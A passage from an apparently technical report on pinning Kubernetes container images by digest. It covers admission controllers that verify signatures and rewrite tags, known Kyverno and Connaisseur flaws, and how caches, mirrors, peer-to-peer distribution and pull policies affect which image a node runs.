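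A bot can also pin a malicious image before anyone notices the attack. Datadog found that half of organisations adopt new library versions within a day of release, and a bot that updated images as quickly would run this risk. A week's delay would have lasted longer than both the KICS and the Trivy exposures, but it would also hold back urgent fixes, so someone has to be able to override it.

Pinning only some of the images in a build can leave them incompatible. In a tutorial from Chainguard, a company that sells container images, one stage of a build uses the latest Python image and the final stage uses a digest that is several months old. The build succeeds, but the program fails when it runs because the two stages have different versions of Python. Chainguard fixes this by pinning both stages to compatible digests.

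A team also has to get the digest into the job file. It learns an image's digest only after publishing the image, and each new build has a new one. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes several tools that can add the digest. Skaffold builds the image, records the digest and writes it into the deployment file. Another tool, gke-deploy, can resolve a tag and deploy the result with a single command. Google warns that the tag may have moved between the decision to deploy and the deployment, which is the time-of-check gap again, and recommends separate steps for production. Admission controllers can also add the digest, but they act even later.

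### Pinned images can disappear

If a registry's clean-up deletes an untagged image, a job that refers to it by digest works only on nodes that already have a copy. On any other node, the pod waits in a state Kubernetes calls ImagePullBackOff, retrying at intervals that grow to five minutes. This failure is safe in that the node doesn't run a different image, but it can stop a long training job from replacing a lost worker.

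Deleted images are common. Malka and colleagues collected the locations and digests of 3,620 images from 2023 build logs. When they tried to download the images, 2,079 (57%) were no longer accessible. Some owners may have made their images private instead of deleting them, and the collection includes many routine builds that nobody meant to keep, so the rate for images in production is probably lower.

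Rebuilding an image rarely brings back a lost digest. Solarin built 1,123 projects twice under the same conditions, and only 30, or 2.7%, gave the same digest both times. Standardising the timestamps made the digests match for another 209. The rest still differed because of factors such as log files, caches and unpinned software versions. Malka and colleagues tried a harder and more realistic task, rebuilding old images less than two years later. Of 5,298 builds that had once succeeded, 3,836 still did, and none of the rebuilt images had its original digest.

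The remedy is a retention rule that keeps every image still in use. The simplest way is to give each deployed image its own tag that never moves, such as a release number, so that the clean-up skips it. Otherwise, an administrator can collect the digests that jobs still refer to and exempt them, or copy outside images into a registry that the team controls. The rule also has to cover the individual images in an index, which often have no tags. A clean-up based only on tags could delete the Arm image while leaving the index in place. Containers would then start normally on x86 hosts but fail on Arm hosts.

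### How many deployments pin by digest

There seems to be no published count for 2025 or 2026 of Kubernetes deployments that pin their images by digest. The nearest figures are for GitHub Actions, which users can pin by commit hash. Datadog reports that only 4% of organisations pin all the public actions they use by hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 6.3% of 382 workflows pin at least one action this way. The share was 15.8% for Java projects and 2.7% for Python projects, which are the most relevant to machine learning.

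The evidence for images themselves is weaker. Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises software research, describes a study of Helm charts, which are ready-made packages for installing applications on Kubernetes. In 89% of the charts the image has a specific version, but the example given, node:19.4.0-alpine3.17, is a tag. Many chart authors may believe that they have pinned an image when they have only chosen a precise label for it. Datadog gives a severity of only "low" to *Image without digest*, its scanning rule for Kubernetes images that lack one.

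If people pin images about as rarely as they pin actions, only a small minority of job files contain digests. The share of running pods with a digest could be much higher, because some clusters add one automatically at admission.

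## How admission controllers replace tags with digests

Few job files contain a digest, but an admission controller can add one while the API server processes the request. The controller looks up the tag, checks the image it points to, and writes that image's digest into the pod spec before Kubernetes stores the pod. The node then pulls by digest, so moving the tag after admission doesn't change which image that pod runs.

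### One request, step by step

Controllers of this kind are usually webhooks, services that the API server calls over the network during admission. Hirschberg (2022), in *CVE-2022-47633*, describes the exchange for Kyverno, an open-source policy engine for Kubernetes. For the training image used earlier, it would go like this:

1. The team submits a pod whose image field is registry.example/lab/train:v1.2.
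2. The API server sends the pod to the controller.
3. The controller asks the registry for the manifest behind v1.2 and gets one with digest *d*.
4. It fetches the signature attached to *d* and checks it against the public key in the cluster's policy.
5. If the signature is valid, the controller approves the request and returns a patch, a short list of edits, that puts *d* in the image field. Otherwise it refuses the request.
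6. The API server applies the patch, runs the validating controllers and stores the pod.
7. The kubelet reads the stored pod, and the container runtime pulls *d*.

The documentation of digester, a small tool from Google, shows the field before and after the patch:

```
image: gcr.io/google-containers/echoserver:1.10

image: gcr.io/google-containers/echoserver:1.10@sha256:cb5c1bdd…
```

The patch adds a digest to *n*, so R(*n*, *t*, *s*) no longer depends on *t* or *s*.

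Kyverno's *Sigstore* page shows this procedure on three test images. Kyverno admits the signed image and rewrites the pod to use its digest. It refuses the other two. The message is "signature not found" for the unsigned image and "invalid signature" for the image signed with someone else's key.

### Tools that verify and tools that only rewrite

Verifying an image and rewriting its tag to a digest are separate jobs, and some tools do only one of them. Kyverno, Connaisseur and the policy-controller described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* can do both. Digester only rewrites, as does Kyverno's sample policy *Resolve Image to Digest*. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, describes an in-house tool called BinauthZ that verifies signatures in a validating controller, which cannot edit a pod.

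| Tool | Verifies signatures | Writes the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno's image verification rules | Yes | Yes, if mutateDigest is on |
| Kyverno's sample policy | No | Yes |
| Sigstore policy-controller | Yes | Yes |
| Connaisseur | Yes | Yes, unless set to validate only |
| Google's digester | No | Yes |
| Block's BinauthZ | Yes | No |

In Kyverno's older policy format, the verifyImages rule has a mutateDigest setting that adds a digest to any matching image name that lacks one. Its verifyDigest setting checks later, in the validating stage, that every matching image has a digest. A third setting, required, checks for a mark that Kyverno leaves on images it has verified. All three are on by default, according to Kyverno. Kyverno verifies images after its other rewriting rules have run, so if one of those rules changes an image's registry address, Kyverno checks the image at the new address.

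Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* documents a newer policy type just for this purpose. It has the same three settings, and a second version lets a team write policies for its own namespace, a named section of the cluster. A team switching to the new type should first check its registry credentials, because from version 1.18 the older rule automatically uses those listed in the pod, whereas the new type needs an administrator to list them in the policy.

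Sigstore's policy-controller acts only in namespaces that an administrator has labelled for it. By default, it rejects any image there that matches no policy. An administrator can also set a policy to warn, which admits images that fail it, or give it a fixed "pass", which admits matching images without checking a signature.

In Connaisseur's validate-only mode, the controller leaves the tag in place. A successful admission then shows only that the tag had a trusted digest at that moment, and the node looks the tag up again later. BinauthZ has the same limitation for any pod that specifies its image by tag. The example result in Block's article identifies its image by digest, which avoids the problem.

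Replacing a tag with a digest is useful even without verification, because every later step then uses the same image. But the digest identifies whatever image the tag points to at that moment, so during the 28 minutes of the KICS attack, digester would have written the digest of a malicious image into the pod. A digest in a stored pod therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the image. Google suggests combining digester with Binary Authorization, its service for admitting only images that have an approved attestation, which is a signed statement about one digest.

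### The condition for safety

A controller that does both jobs handles two digests, the one it verifies and the one it writes:

*d*(verify) = R(*n*, *t*1, *s*) and *d*(write) = R(*n*, *t*2, *s*)

Replacing a tag with a digest is safe only if the digest the controller writes is the same one it checked. The controller can guarantee this by looking up the tag once and using the result for both the check and the rewrite. If it queries the registry again, the tag may have moved between the two lookups, which recreates the time-of-check gap inside the controller.

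SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* describes a programming interface with a function that verifies an image's signature and, if the signature is valid, returns the digest it verified. This makes it easy to write a policy that starts containers from that digest instead of the tag, but the documentation makes the policy author responsible for doing so.

### CVE-2022-47633: a second lookup

Kyverno 1.8.3 did not meet this condition. It resolved the tag, fetched the signature for the resulting digest and verified it correctly. It then requested the manifest by tag a second time to get the digest for the patch. A malicious registry, or a malicious proxy in front of an honest one, could answer the first request with the manifest of a signed image and the second with the manifest of an unsigned image, so that Kyverno verified the signed image but wrote the unsigned image's digest into the patch.

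The node couldn't detect the substitution, because the pod specified B and the node downloaded B. Someone who inspected the stored pod afterwards would have seen a digest and might have assumed that the check had worked.

Hirschberg, of the security company ARMO, reported the flaw on 14 December 2022. It affects Kyverno 1.8.3 and 1.8.4. A week later, Kyverno released the fix in version 1.8.5, which writes the same digest that it verified. OSV's *GHSA-m3cq-xcx9-3gvm* (2022) rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10.

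For clusters that couldn't update, the advisory recommends a policy that allows only trusted registries. Kyverno's maintainers write that such a policy would prevent the attack. It would if the attacker had to persuade a user to pull through an unfamiliar proxy, but not if the attacker took over a registry that the cluster already trusts, a route the maintainers also describe. An uncompromised registry could in principle also have triggered the fault if a publisher moved the tag between the two requests, although the interval was probably very short.

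### CVE-2023-47630: an unchecked answer

The next flaw needed only one lookup. Korczynski and Korczynski found it during an audit of Kyverno that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for (*Kyverno 2023 Security Audit Report*, 2023). Kyverno (2023) locates the flaw in the image loader, which fetches information about an image for policies to use.

When a pod named its image by digest *x*, the loader asked the registry for *x* but didn't check that the answer was *x*. A compromised registry could describe a different image, with digest *y*, and Kyverno would pass *y* to the policy. The auditors cited the sample policy that rewrites images to digests. It writes whatever digest the loader returns, so it could replace the digest a reviewer had approved with one an attacker had chosen. The condition must therefore also require that, if the submitted name already contains a digest, the digest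 verified and written is the same one.

Published accounts disagree about who was at risk. GitLab's *CVE-2023-47630* (2023) describes users who pull "by digests and from trusted registries" as safe. The auditors say that only users who name images by digest were affected, and only if their policies relied on the digest that the loader returned. The auditors' version makes more sense, because a malicious registry can already return any image when a pod names only a tag. Using a registry that no attacker controlled therefore kept users safe, but pulling by digest alone did not.

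It is also unclear which release first contained the fix. The text of GitHub's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-3HFQ-CX9J-923W* (2023), gives 1.11.0, but the advisory's version data gives 1.10.5, as does GitLab. Both releases probably contain the fix, which would make 1.10.5 the earliest safe version. GitLab lists a severity of 7.1 and no evidence of exploitation.

### Another image's digest

In March 2022 a Connaisseur user reported a fault that occurred without an attack. Their test system routinely started about 40 pods at once in a new namespace, and with Connaisseur 2.5.1 installed, some of the pods failed to start. According to the original issue, reproduced in Lightrun's *ImageRef is mutated with the wrong digest* (2022), Connaisseur had given them the digest of a different image, which the test system was deploying from another repository at the same time. The fault was intermittent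 and appeared under heavy load. A release candidate of version 2.5.2 fixed it for the user.

The pods failed with a "not found" error because a node looks for a digest in the repository specified by the image name, and that repository did not contain the other image. This failure was lucky, because if the two images had shared a repository, as lab/train:v1.2 and lab/train:v1.3 do, the node would presumably have found the digest and run the wrong version. A signature check might not have prevented this, since the same team may have signed both images.

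All three bugs produced a well-formed digest in the image field. An operator can test for them by resolving a tag independently, submitting a pod that uses the tag, and comparing the stored digest with the one they resolved. To catch a fault like Connaisseur's, the operator has to submit pods with many different images at the same time.

### What a cached verdict can get wrong

Checking a signature takes several network requests, and a large job can create dozens of pods in seconds. Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?* warns that even a modest deployment can hit a registry's rate limits if the controller checks every pod from scratch, so controllers cache recent results. By default, Kyverno caches up to 1,000 successful results for 60 minutes. Block caches both approvals and refusals for an hour, but not results caused by temporary faults such as a network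 timeout.

How far a cached verdict can go wrong depends on the identifier the controller stored it under. If that was a digest, the verdict still applies to the same image contents, but other information behind it may be out of date. For example, the team may have since withdrawn the signing key or removed the signature from the registry. Kyverno drops a cached verdict when the policy changes, but it doesn't detect a change in the registry until the entry expires.

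A verdict filed under a tag is riskier. Suppose the controller approves v1.2 at 10:00, when the tag points to signed image A, and someone moves the tag to unsigned image B at 10:20. Another pod asks for v1.2 at 10:30. Three outcomes are possible:

- The cache holds digest A along with the approval, and the controller writes A. The pod runs an older image than the tag now names, but a verified one.
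- The cache holds only the approval, and the controller looks up the tag again to write the digest. It writes B, which nobody has verified. This is the 2022 flaw again, with half an hour between the lookups.
- The controller writes no digest. The node looks up the tag for itself and may also run B.

Kyverno's and Block's caches both use the image reference as part of the key. Kyverno's documentation describes the key but doesn't specify whether the verified digest is stored with it. To find out, an administrator can repeat the example in a test cluster with the cache on. They would admit a signed image by tag, move the tag to an unsigned image, then submit a second pod within the hour and read its image field. If the field contains the unsigned image's digest, the cache should stay off for images named by tag.

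Cached refusals err on the side of safety but can confuse people. If a developer submits an image before signing it, Block's controller caches the refusal, and signing the image a minute later may not help until the cached refusal expires after an hour.

### Which images the controller sees

The API server sends the controller a Kubernetes object, and the controller has to find the image names in it. Any name it misses keeps its tag, and the image is not verified.

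A pod can have init containers, which run before the main containers, for example to download data, and are listed separately. Digester replaces tags with digests in both lists. The sample Kyverno policy, as printed in the audit report, checks only the main containers, so an init container would keep its tag. Users can also add a temporary container to a running pod for debugging, and Chainguard says a controller needs extra logic to handle these.

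Several of Kyverno's example policies apply only when someone creates a pod, while others also cover updates. Under a policy that covers only creation, a user could start a pod with a signed image and then edit the pod to use an unsigned one.

**Pod templates.** A Deployment, which keeps a fixed number of pods running, contains a pod template, as does a Job. A CronJob, which starts Jobs on a schedule, has the template one level deeper. Block checks only pods, because every workload eventually becomes pods. This covers everything the API server admits, but a user may see their Deployment accepted and discover later that its pods can't start. To avoid that confusion, Sigstore also checks Deployments, Jobs and CronJobs by default.

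For a training job, the choice also affects whether all the workers run the same image. If the controller rewrites the template when the team submits the Job, it looks up the tag once and all eight pods inherit the digest. If it rewrites only pods, it looks up the tag for each one, and the workers can get different images if the tag moves between lookups.

Connaisseur relies on the template even more. By default, it admits a pod without a new check if the object that created the pod lists the same image, as Connaisseur's *Automatic Child Approval* explains. This avoids repeated work. It also keeps Connaisseur from applying the wrong rule when an administrator has written one rule for image:tag and a looser one for every other version of that image. Once Connaisseur has replaced the tag with a digest, the pod no longer matches the specific rule, so a second check would apply the looser one.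 The drawback is that if a Deployment was already running when the administrator installed Connaisseur, Connaisseur doesn't check it until someone deploys it again, even if its pods restart.

Kubeflow Trainer's TrainJob and the JobSet it produces are custom types, which an admission controller doesn't handle unless someone configures it to. Sigstore's policy-controller can select seven types (pods, Jobs, CronJobs, Deployments and three others), but not TrainJob or JobSet. Kyverno's newer policy type finds images in pods and pod templates automatically, and for custom types the administrator adds an expression that specifies where the images are. Even without such an expression, a controller can still process the image when the JobSet's Jobs or their pods go through admission. An administrator can also put a digest in the TrainingRuntime, which pins the image for every TrainJob that uses that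 runtime.

**Containers that another webhook adds.** Clusters often use mutating webhooks to add helper containers, such as log collectors, to a pod. Chainguard points out that the order in which mutating webhooks run is undefined, so a helper added after the image controller has run keeps its tag. Kubernetes can call a webhook again if a later one changes the object, but this adds lookups. Chainguard recommends verifying images in a separate webhook after all mutation is finished. Kyverno's verifyDigest and required settings work this way, because validating controllers run on the finished pod. Checking only for digests would block a helper with a tag, but would accept an unsigned helper whose image name already contained a digest.

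Image volumes let a pod mount an image as a read-only folder without running it. The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36 and is a convenient way to deliver model weights. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how long a new copy of a server for a 70-billion-parameter model took to start. It took 11.7 seconds on a node that had already stored the weights as an image, compared with 40.7 minutes when the server had to download them again from object storage. Many teams are likely to adopt the feature because it can save so much time.

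Current tools don't check these images by default. According to Kliukovkin's July 2026 study, both Kyverno and policy-controller need custom configuration even to find the image name in a volume. A pod could have a verified digest for its program and an unverified tag for its model. The ordering problem applies here too, because the name may be added to the pod late. KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes, uses its own webhook to turn a model's address into an image volume. Kliukovkin, who wrote that part of KServe, still prefers image volumes to downloads, because a controller can at least find and verify the name. When an init container downloads the weights from a storage bucket, it does so after admission, so no admission controller can check them.

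Some requests skip the controller. Digester and policy-controller work only in labelled namespaces. If a webhook doesn't answer in time, Kubernetes either refuses the request or lets it through unchanged, depending on the failurePolicy setting. Block refuses requests after ten seconds, except in system namespaces, where it lets them through and raises an alert if this happens too often. Letting requests through keeps the cluster running during an outage, but pods admitted during that time keep their tags.

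### Commit, submission or pod creation

A team can resolve the tag when it commits the job file, when it submits the job or when Kubernetes creates each pod. All three options give the node a digest, but they differ in how closely that digest matches what the reviewer approved.

Suppose a reviewer examines the tag v1.2 on Monday, when it points to image A. The publisher moves the tag to image B on Wednesday. On Thursday the team submits a job with eight worker pods, and the publisher moves the tag to image C when only five of the pods exist. The publisher has signed all three images.

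| Tag resolved at | What the reviewer approved | What the eight workers run |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, before the review | Digest A | All run A |
| Job submission | The tag v1.2 | All run B |
| Pod creation | The tag v1.2 | Five run B, three run C |

The controller verifies a signature in every row and reports no problem. It can confirm that the publisher signed B and C, but it has no record of which image the reviewer looked at on Monday. Resolving the tag at submission keeps a job's workers on the same image, but resolving it at pod creation may not, because each replacement pod triggers another lookup. The risk of a mismatch between workers therefore grows the longer the job runs. With either method, the running image is tied to the review only if the reviewed file contains the digest.

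Chainguard recommends the first option as the most reliable, in an article by the person who wrote the first version of policy-controller. A controller that resolves tags needs permission to edit workloads across the cluster and to pull every image in use, which may mean holding passwords for private registries. It also has to handle caching, rate limits and the order of webhooks correctly. If the file already contains digests, the controller only has to verify them. Chainguard ends the article by offering a signing product it sells, so it has a reason to make the home-made alternative sound difficult. But the two Kyverno flaws support its point, since both arose in the code that turned a name into a digest.

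Rewriting tags at admission is useful because most files will never contain a digest. A cluster runs charts from outside vendors, helper containers that webhooks add and jobs that users write in a hurry. A controller covers all of them without anyone having to change a file, and a single administrator can switch it on. Refusing every tag would be stricter, but it would block most of the cluster's ordinary work on the day the rule took effect.

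Rewriting can cause problems because the stored object no longer matches the submitted file. Some deployment tools report an error when the two differ, which is why Connaisseur added its validate-only option. Other software reads the image field to find out which version is running. Geek Cookbook's *kubeadm cant install if coredns pod uses image digest* (2023) describes how kubeadm, a tool for setting up Kubernetes clusters, inspected a pod that Connaisseur had rewritten. The field contained both v1.8.6 and a digest, and the installation failed because kubeadm read the digest as the version number. The only workaround it gives is to stop Connaisseur from rewriting that image.

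The two approaches also work together. Digester can run on a developer's machine or in the build system, where it writes digests into the files before review, and then in the cluster, where it resolves the remaining tags. Kyverno's mutateDigest adds a digest only where one is missing. With either tool, the jobs that a team has pinned keep the digest their reviewer approved, and everything else at least gets a fixed image at admission.

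## Mirrors, caches and proxies between the registry and the node

If an admission controller leaves the tag in the pod spec, the node looks the tag up again. In a large cluster, the node often queries a mirror or cache instead of the original registry. R(*n*, *t*, *s*) can then give two digests at the same moment, because *s* differs.

### Why large clusters use them

If 500 nodes start a job from a 20-gigabyte image and each downloads it from a public registry, 10 terabytes come in over the cluster's internet connection. A pull-through cache, which fetches an image once and keeps a copy, reduces that to 20 gigabytes. It also helps a cluster stay within public registries' download limits, which is the reason Red Hat gives for running its Quay registry as a pull-through cache. Other clusters have little or no internet access, often on purpose. For these, Sidero Labs, which makes an operating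 system for Kubernetes nodes, suggests filling a local mirror with the required images ahead of time.

The team can send a node to such a server by writing the server's address into the image name. Harbor's *Configure Proxy Cache*, for example, tells users to put the Harbor server and project in front of the usual name. Alternatively, an administrator can leave the image names alone and change the container runtime's settings on each node. Job files and vendors' charts then work unmodified, but nobody can tell from a job file which server will resolve the tag.

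### Permission to serve and permission to resolve

containerd reads its mirror settings from files called hosts.toml, one for each registry. According to containerd's *Registry Configuration*, the file lists hosts in order of preference. containerd tries them in that order and then falls back to the original registry, unless the administrator has named another server as the fallback. It also adds the original registry's name to each request it sends to a mirror, so one mirror can stand in for several registries.

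Each host has a list of capabilities. A host with `pull` may deliver content, and a host with `resolve` may convert a tag into a digest. The security blogger u1f383 traces a pull by tag through containerd's code:

1. containerd skips every host that lacks `resolve` and sends the others, in order, a HEAD request for the tag. This type of request returns only headers, without the document itself.
2. It reads the digest from a header in the response.
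3. It requests the manifest by that digest, and then the configuration and layers by theirs. A host that has only `pull` can serve all of these.

A mirror with only `pull` therefore cannot influence which image the node runs. containerd's documentation calls resolving a trusted operation, which a private mirror may perform but a public one never should. But the example in *containerd registry configuration*, written for users of the cluster management system Gardener, gives both `pull` and `resolve` to a host whose name begins with "public-mirror".

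Limiting a mirror to `pull` adds little overhead if the nodes can reach the original registry. Each pull by tag sends one small request there, and the mirror still serves most of the data. Harbor uses HEAD requests to check Docker Hub for updates, and according to the project, these don't count towards the download limit. On an isolated network, the nodes can't reach the original registry, so either the mirror has to resolve tags or the job files have to contain digests.

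If the mirror does resolve tags, the digest a node gets also depends on whether the mirror is working. By default, containerd waits up to 30 seconds for a connection before it gives up on a host. If one of eight nodes can't connect to the mirror, it gets the original registry's digest for the tag while the other seven get the mirror's.

CRI-O offers the same choice in a different file. In *containers-registries.conf*, Baude (2017) lists three options for each mirror: all pulls, only pulls by digest, or only pulls by tag. The default is all pulls, although Baude warns that a tag can yield different images on different servers. OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes product, at first used mirrors only for pulls by digest. Red Hat received a request to support tags as well, because nodes ignored the mirror for any image named by tag and Docker Hub had begun to limit downloads. OpenShift now has separate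 settings for digests and tags, according to Red Hat's *imagedigestmirrorset config openshift io v1*, so an administrator has to turn on tag mirroring deliberately.

### Different servers for the controller and the node

These settings apply to the container runtime on the node. An admission controller contacts registries separately and normally uses the address in the image name. The fault report *`require-image-signature` Kyverno Policy blocks deployments while in `Audit` mode*, from the US Defense Department software platform Big Bang, describes a case in which Kyverno tried to contact the registry in the image name and the connection timed out. Kyverno then blocked the pod, even though the policy was in a mode meant only to report problems.

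A cluster without internet access is likely to get this error, because its nodes can pull images through the mirror but the controller can't reach the registry. Giving the controller internet access removes the error, but the controller and the nodes then query different servers.

Missing signatures gave teams another reason to send the controller to the original registry. Until 17 April 2026, the pull-through cache in Amazon's ECR registry did not return signatures attached to images in the upstream registry, so users had to fetch them by hand. The cache now fetches and stores them automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon ECR Pull Through Cache Now Supports Referrer Discovery and Sync* (2026).

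The split can go wrong, for example, when a cache checks each tag at most once every six hours and a controller verifies signatures at the original registry but leaves the tag in the pod.

- 08:00: A node pulls v1.2 through the cache. The cache asks the registry, gets image A and stores it.
- 09:00: The team fixes a security flaw and points v1.2 at image B.
- 10:00: The team submits a training job. The controller asks the registry, gets B, finds a valid signature and admits the pods.
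- 10:01: The nodes ask the cache. Its last check was two hours ago, so it returns A without contacting the registry.

In the notation used so far:

R(*n*, 10:00, registry) = B

R(*n*, 10:01, cache) = A

Both responses are correct by the servers' own rules. The registry returns the tag's current digest, and the cache returns a digest less than six hours old. The controller verified the fixed image, but all eight workers run the flawed one. The `Always` pull policy would not have helped, because the runtime would still send its request to the cache.

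The result depends on whether the node asks for a tag or a digest, and on whether the cache has checked the tag since it moved:

| The node asks for | Fresh cache | Stale cache |
|---|---|---|
| The tag v1.2 | Runs B | Runs A, which the controller did not check |
| The digest of B | Runs B | Runs B once the cache or another host has fetched it; otherwise the pull fails |

A fresh cache gives the right image for a tag only until the tag moves again. If the pod specifies the image by digest instead, the worst result is that the pod doesn't start.

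### How old a cached tag can be

Real caches can wait longer than six hours before checking the upstream registry. AWS's *Sync an upstream registry with an Amazon ECR private registry* says that ECR contacts the upstream registry only if it last checked the image more than 24 hours ago. If the update fails, ECR serves the last image it stored, so a tag can be out of date by more than a day.

Making tags immutable in the cached repository prevents ECR from updating a tag when it changes upstream, so nodes keep getting the first image that ECR stored under that tag. This protects them from a later malicious push upstream, but once the publisher moves the tag, a controller that looks it up in the original registry will resolve it to a different image from the one the nodes pull.

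Other caches check the original registry more often. Docker's registry software for mirroring Docker Hub contacts Docker Hub on every pull by tag. Harbor also checks on every request, but if it can't reach the original registry, it serves its stored copy, which may be out of date.

A cache's delay can help or harm, depending on when the cache checks the tag. In the KICS attack, a cache with a 24-hour rule that had checked the tag an hour earlier would have kept serving the clean image. One that checked during the 28 minutes would have stored the malicious image and could have served it for another day. If caches check once a day at random times, about 2% of them (28 minutes out of 1,440) would have stored the malicious image. A controller that queried Docker Hub that evening would have examined the restored image, while nodes behind one of those caches ran the malware.

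### Kyverno and the Harbor cache

One remedy is to put the cache's address in the image name, so that the controller and the node contact the same server. Kyverno's sample policy *Replace Image Registry With Harbor* rewrites names this way, though it still needs access to the source registry to look up the image's details. One user's experience suggests that even a shared cache can return two different results.

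The user describes it in Kyverno's *[Bug] ClusterPolicy unable to verify signatures from harbor*. They ran Kyverno 1.13 and named their image through a Harbor proxy cache in front of Docker Hub. Five images had carried the same tag. Four had signatures, but the newest did not. The user then tried each combination of Kyverno's two digest settings:

| mutateDigest | verifyDigest | What the user reported |
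|---|---|---|
| On | On | The cluster pulled an old image |
| On | Off | The cluster pulled an old image |
| Off | On | Kyverno refused the Deployment because of a "missing digest" |
| Off | Off | The cluster pulled the newest image, which had no signature |

The refusal puzzled the user but is normal for that combination of settings. In the first two rows, Harbor seems to have given Kyverno the digest of the image that the tag originally pointed to, and Kyverno wrote that digest into the object.

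The last row is the most worrying, because the policy required a signature and an unsigned image ran anyway. Kyverno probably looked up the tag in Harbor, received an old signed image and approved it without replacing the tag with the image's digest. The node probably then looked up the same tag in Harbor and received the newest image. Kyverno 1.8.5 fixed a double lookup with a similar effect, but here the node makes the second lookup.

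This is a single user's account, without logs or a diagnosis. But the user said the problem never occurred when pulling directly from Docker Hub, and that they had turned off the controller's cache of verification results, so Harbor is the likelier source of the old digest.

A known flaw in Kyverno doesn't explain the result. According to Kyverno's *GHSA 46mp 8w32 6g94* (2025), versions from 1.13.0 up to but not including 1.13.5 ignored two policy fields that restrict who may sign an image. The user's policy relied on both fields, so Kyverno may have accepted signatures from unauthorized signers, but it should still have rejected an unsigned image.

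The cause may lie in how Harbor records tags. A client can request a manifest with HEAD or with GET, which returns the whole document, and Harbor's proxy handles the two differently. *Fix manifest list never being stored in proxy-cache projects* (cnmcavoy, 2024) reports that Harbor could serve an index without storing it permanently, because clients sent only a HEAD request for the index and then a GET request for one image inside it. *Add manifestcache push for tag and digest to local repository* (raphaelzoellner, 2024) proposes a fix that would store a manifest under both its tag and its digest when Harbor has both. According to Broadcom's *Proxy cache isn't tagging images*, Harbor versions before 2.15 can store an image without its tag if a copying tool skips the HEAD request.

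If Harbor's stored tag falls behind in a way like this, Kyverno and the node could get different digests by sending different request types. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. An operator can test their own proxy by moving a throwaway tag at the original registry, requesting it through the proxy with both HEAD and GET, and comparing the digests with the original registry's.

### When other nodes resolve the tag

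In peer-to-peer distribution, nodes download images from one another. Spegel does this for containerd and is included in K3s and RKE2, two packaged versions of Kubernetes. K3s' *strategies for large images* (2025) recommends it because it makes pulls faster and less dependent on outside networks.

With Spegel, any node that has an image can resolve its tag for the others. Each node advertises the images it holds, and containerd tries these peers before other servers. The Spegel project warns that a developer who pushes a new image under an existing tag may therefore keep getting the old one. ECR's cache checks upstream again after a day, but a tag resolved by a peer can stay out of date for as long as a node keeps the old image.

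The result can also depend on network delays. Chainguard lists default settings that turn on tag resolution and allow 20 milliseconds to find a peer. If a tag has moved, a node that finds a peer in time may get the old digest, while a node that doesn't can get the new one from the registry. Administrators can exclude chosen tags, and RKE2 always excludes `latest` because it moves so often.

Pulling images from peers also creates a security risk. RKE2's *Embedded Registry Mirror* warns that someone who can add images to containerd's store on one node may be able to "poison" a tag for the rest of the cluster, because the other nodes accept the advertised tag without checking the original registry. Nodes can also get private images from a peer without giving the registry any credentials. The feature is off by default, and the documentation advises against using it in clusters whose nodes aren't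 equally trusted.

For integrity, RKE2 recommends using digests, which nobody can poison in this way. Spegel suggests running Google's digester alongside it, so that the registry resolves the tag for each new pod and the peers supply only the content.

Dragonfly, another peer-to-peer system, can leave tag lookups to the registry. Dragonfly's *Mirror Mode* describes a setup in which containerd sends its requests to a Dragonfly program on the same node. The sample rule uses the peer network only for layers and other objects requested by SHA-256 digest. A tag lookup doesn't match that rule, so it should go to the original registry. Nodes still share most of the data. According to Dragonfly, when a node requests an object that is new to the cluster, a designated peer downloads it from the source, and other nodes can then get it from peers. Widening the rule to include tag lookups could bring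 back stale tags.

### What a digest doesn't protect against

When a node pulls an image by digest, the hash checks are the same whether the bytes come from a public mirror, a cache or another node, so the cluster doesn't have to trust these servers for integrity. Red Hat's *Can't pull container images from undercloud because of digest mismatch* describes a local registry that served a layer with the wrong contents, and the pull failed with the message "Digest did not match". The client had asked for a tag, so a hash check would not have caught a different manifest.

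A mirror can resolve a tag and still fail to deliver the image. *Troubleshooting* for kuik, a tool that sends pods to registries where their images are available, describes proxies that resolve a tag after the manifest behind it has gone. Some registries with security scanners also resolve a tag but block requests for the manifest by digest. In both cases, a monitoring tool that checks only the tag reports the image as available, while pods fail on every node without a local copy. Requesting the manifest by digest is a better test.

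A mirror can also deliver a malicious image after the original registry has removed it. If a team has pinned that image, every hash will match. Harbor does not serve an image that has disappeared from the original registry, but it serves its stored copy if it can't reach that registry. ECR keeps serving its last stored image whenever an update fails. This is why Docker told KICS users to purge the malicious digests from pull-through registries and mirrors. In a cluster that uses Spegel, every node is a mirror, so administrators also have to remove the image from each node's disk.

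## Which image the node takes from its own disk

A node keeps the images it has pulled, and many pods start from those copies without contacting a registry or mirror. In that case, *s* in R(*n*, *t*, *s*) is the node's own table of names, whose entries may be months out of date. Until June 2026, a flaw in containerd also let one user of a cluster change an entry for everyone else on the node.

### How Kubernetes chooses the pull policy

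If a job file doesn't set a pull policy, Kubernetes chooses one when someone submits the object, based on how the file names the image:

| Image name in the file | Policy |
|---|---|
| With a digest | IfNotPresent |
| With the tag latest | Always |
| With neither a tag nor a digest | Always |
| With any other tag | IfNotPresent |

These rules work well if the latest tag moves to new images and version tags such as v1.2 don't. The consultancy ATIX describes a customer whose log collector, scraper:27.15, read logs through Docker, but the cluster had since switched to containerd. The image's publisher reused the tag for an updated image that supported containerd, but a node that already had the old image kept running it. Setting the pull policy to Always solved the problem.

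Kubernetes doesn't revise the pull policy when the image field changes. Suppose a team creates a Deployment with lab/train:v1.2, which gets IfNotPresent, and later edits the image to lab/train:latest. The policy stays at IfNotPresent, so a node with an old copy of latest keeps using it. A Deployment that starts with latest and later gets a digest keeps Always. Its pods then need to reach a registry at every start, even though the digest can only refer to one image. An admission controller that adds a digest may have the same effect, because the API server may already have filled in Always for the tag. A team that switches between tags and digests should therefore set the policy explicitly.

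### What runs after a tag has moved

Suppose a node pulled v1.2 when the tag pointed to image A, and the publisher has since moved it to image B.

| Name in the pod | Policy | Where the lookup happens | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag v1.2 | Always | Registry or mirror | B, or whatever the mirror returns |
| Tag v1.2 | IfNotPresent | The node's table | A |
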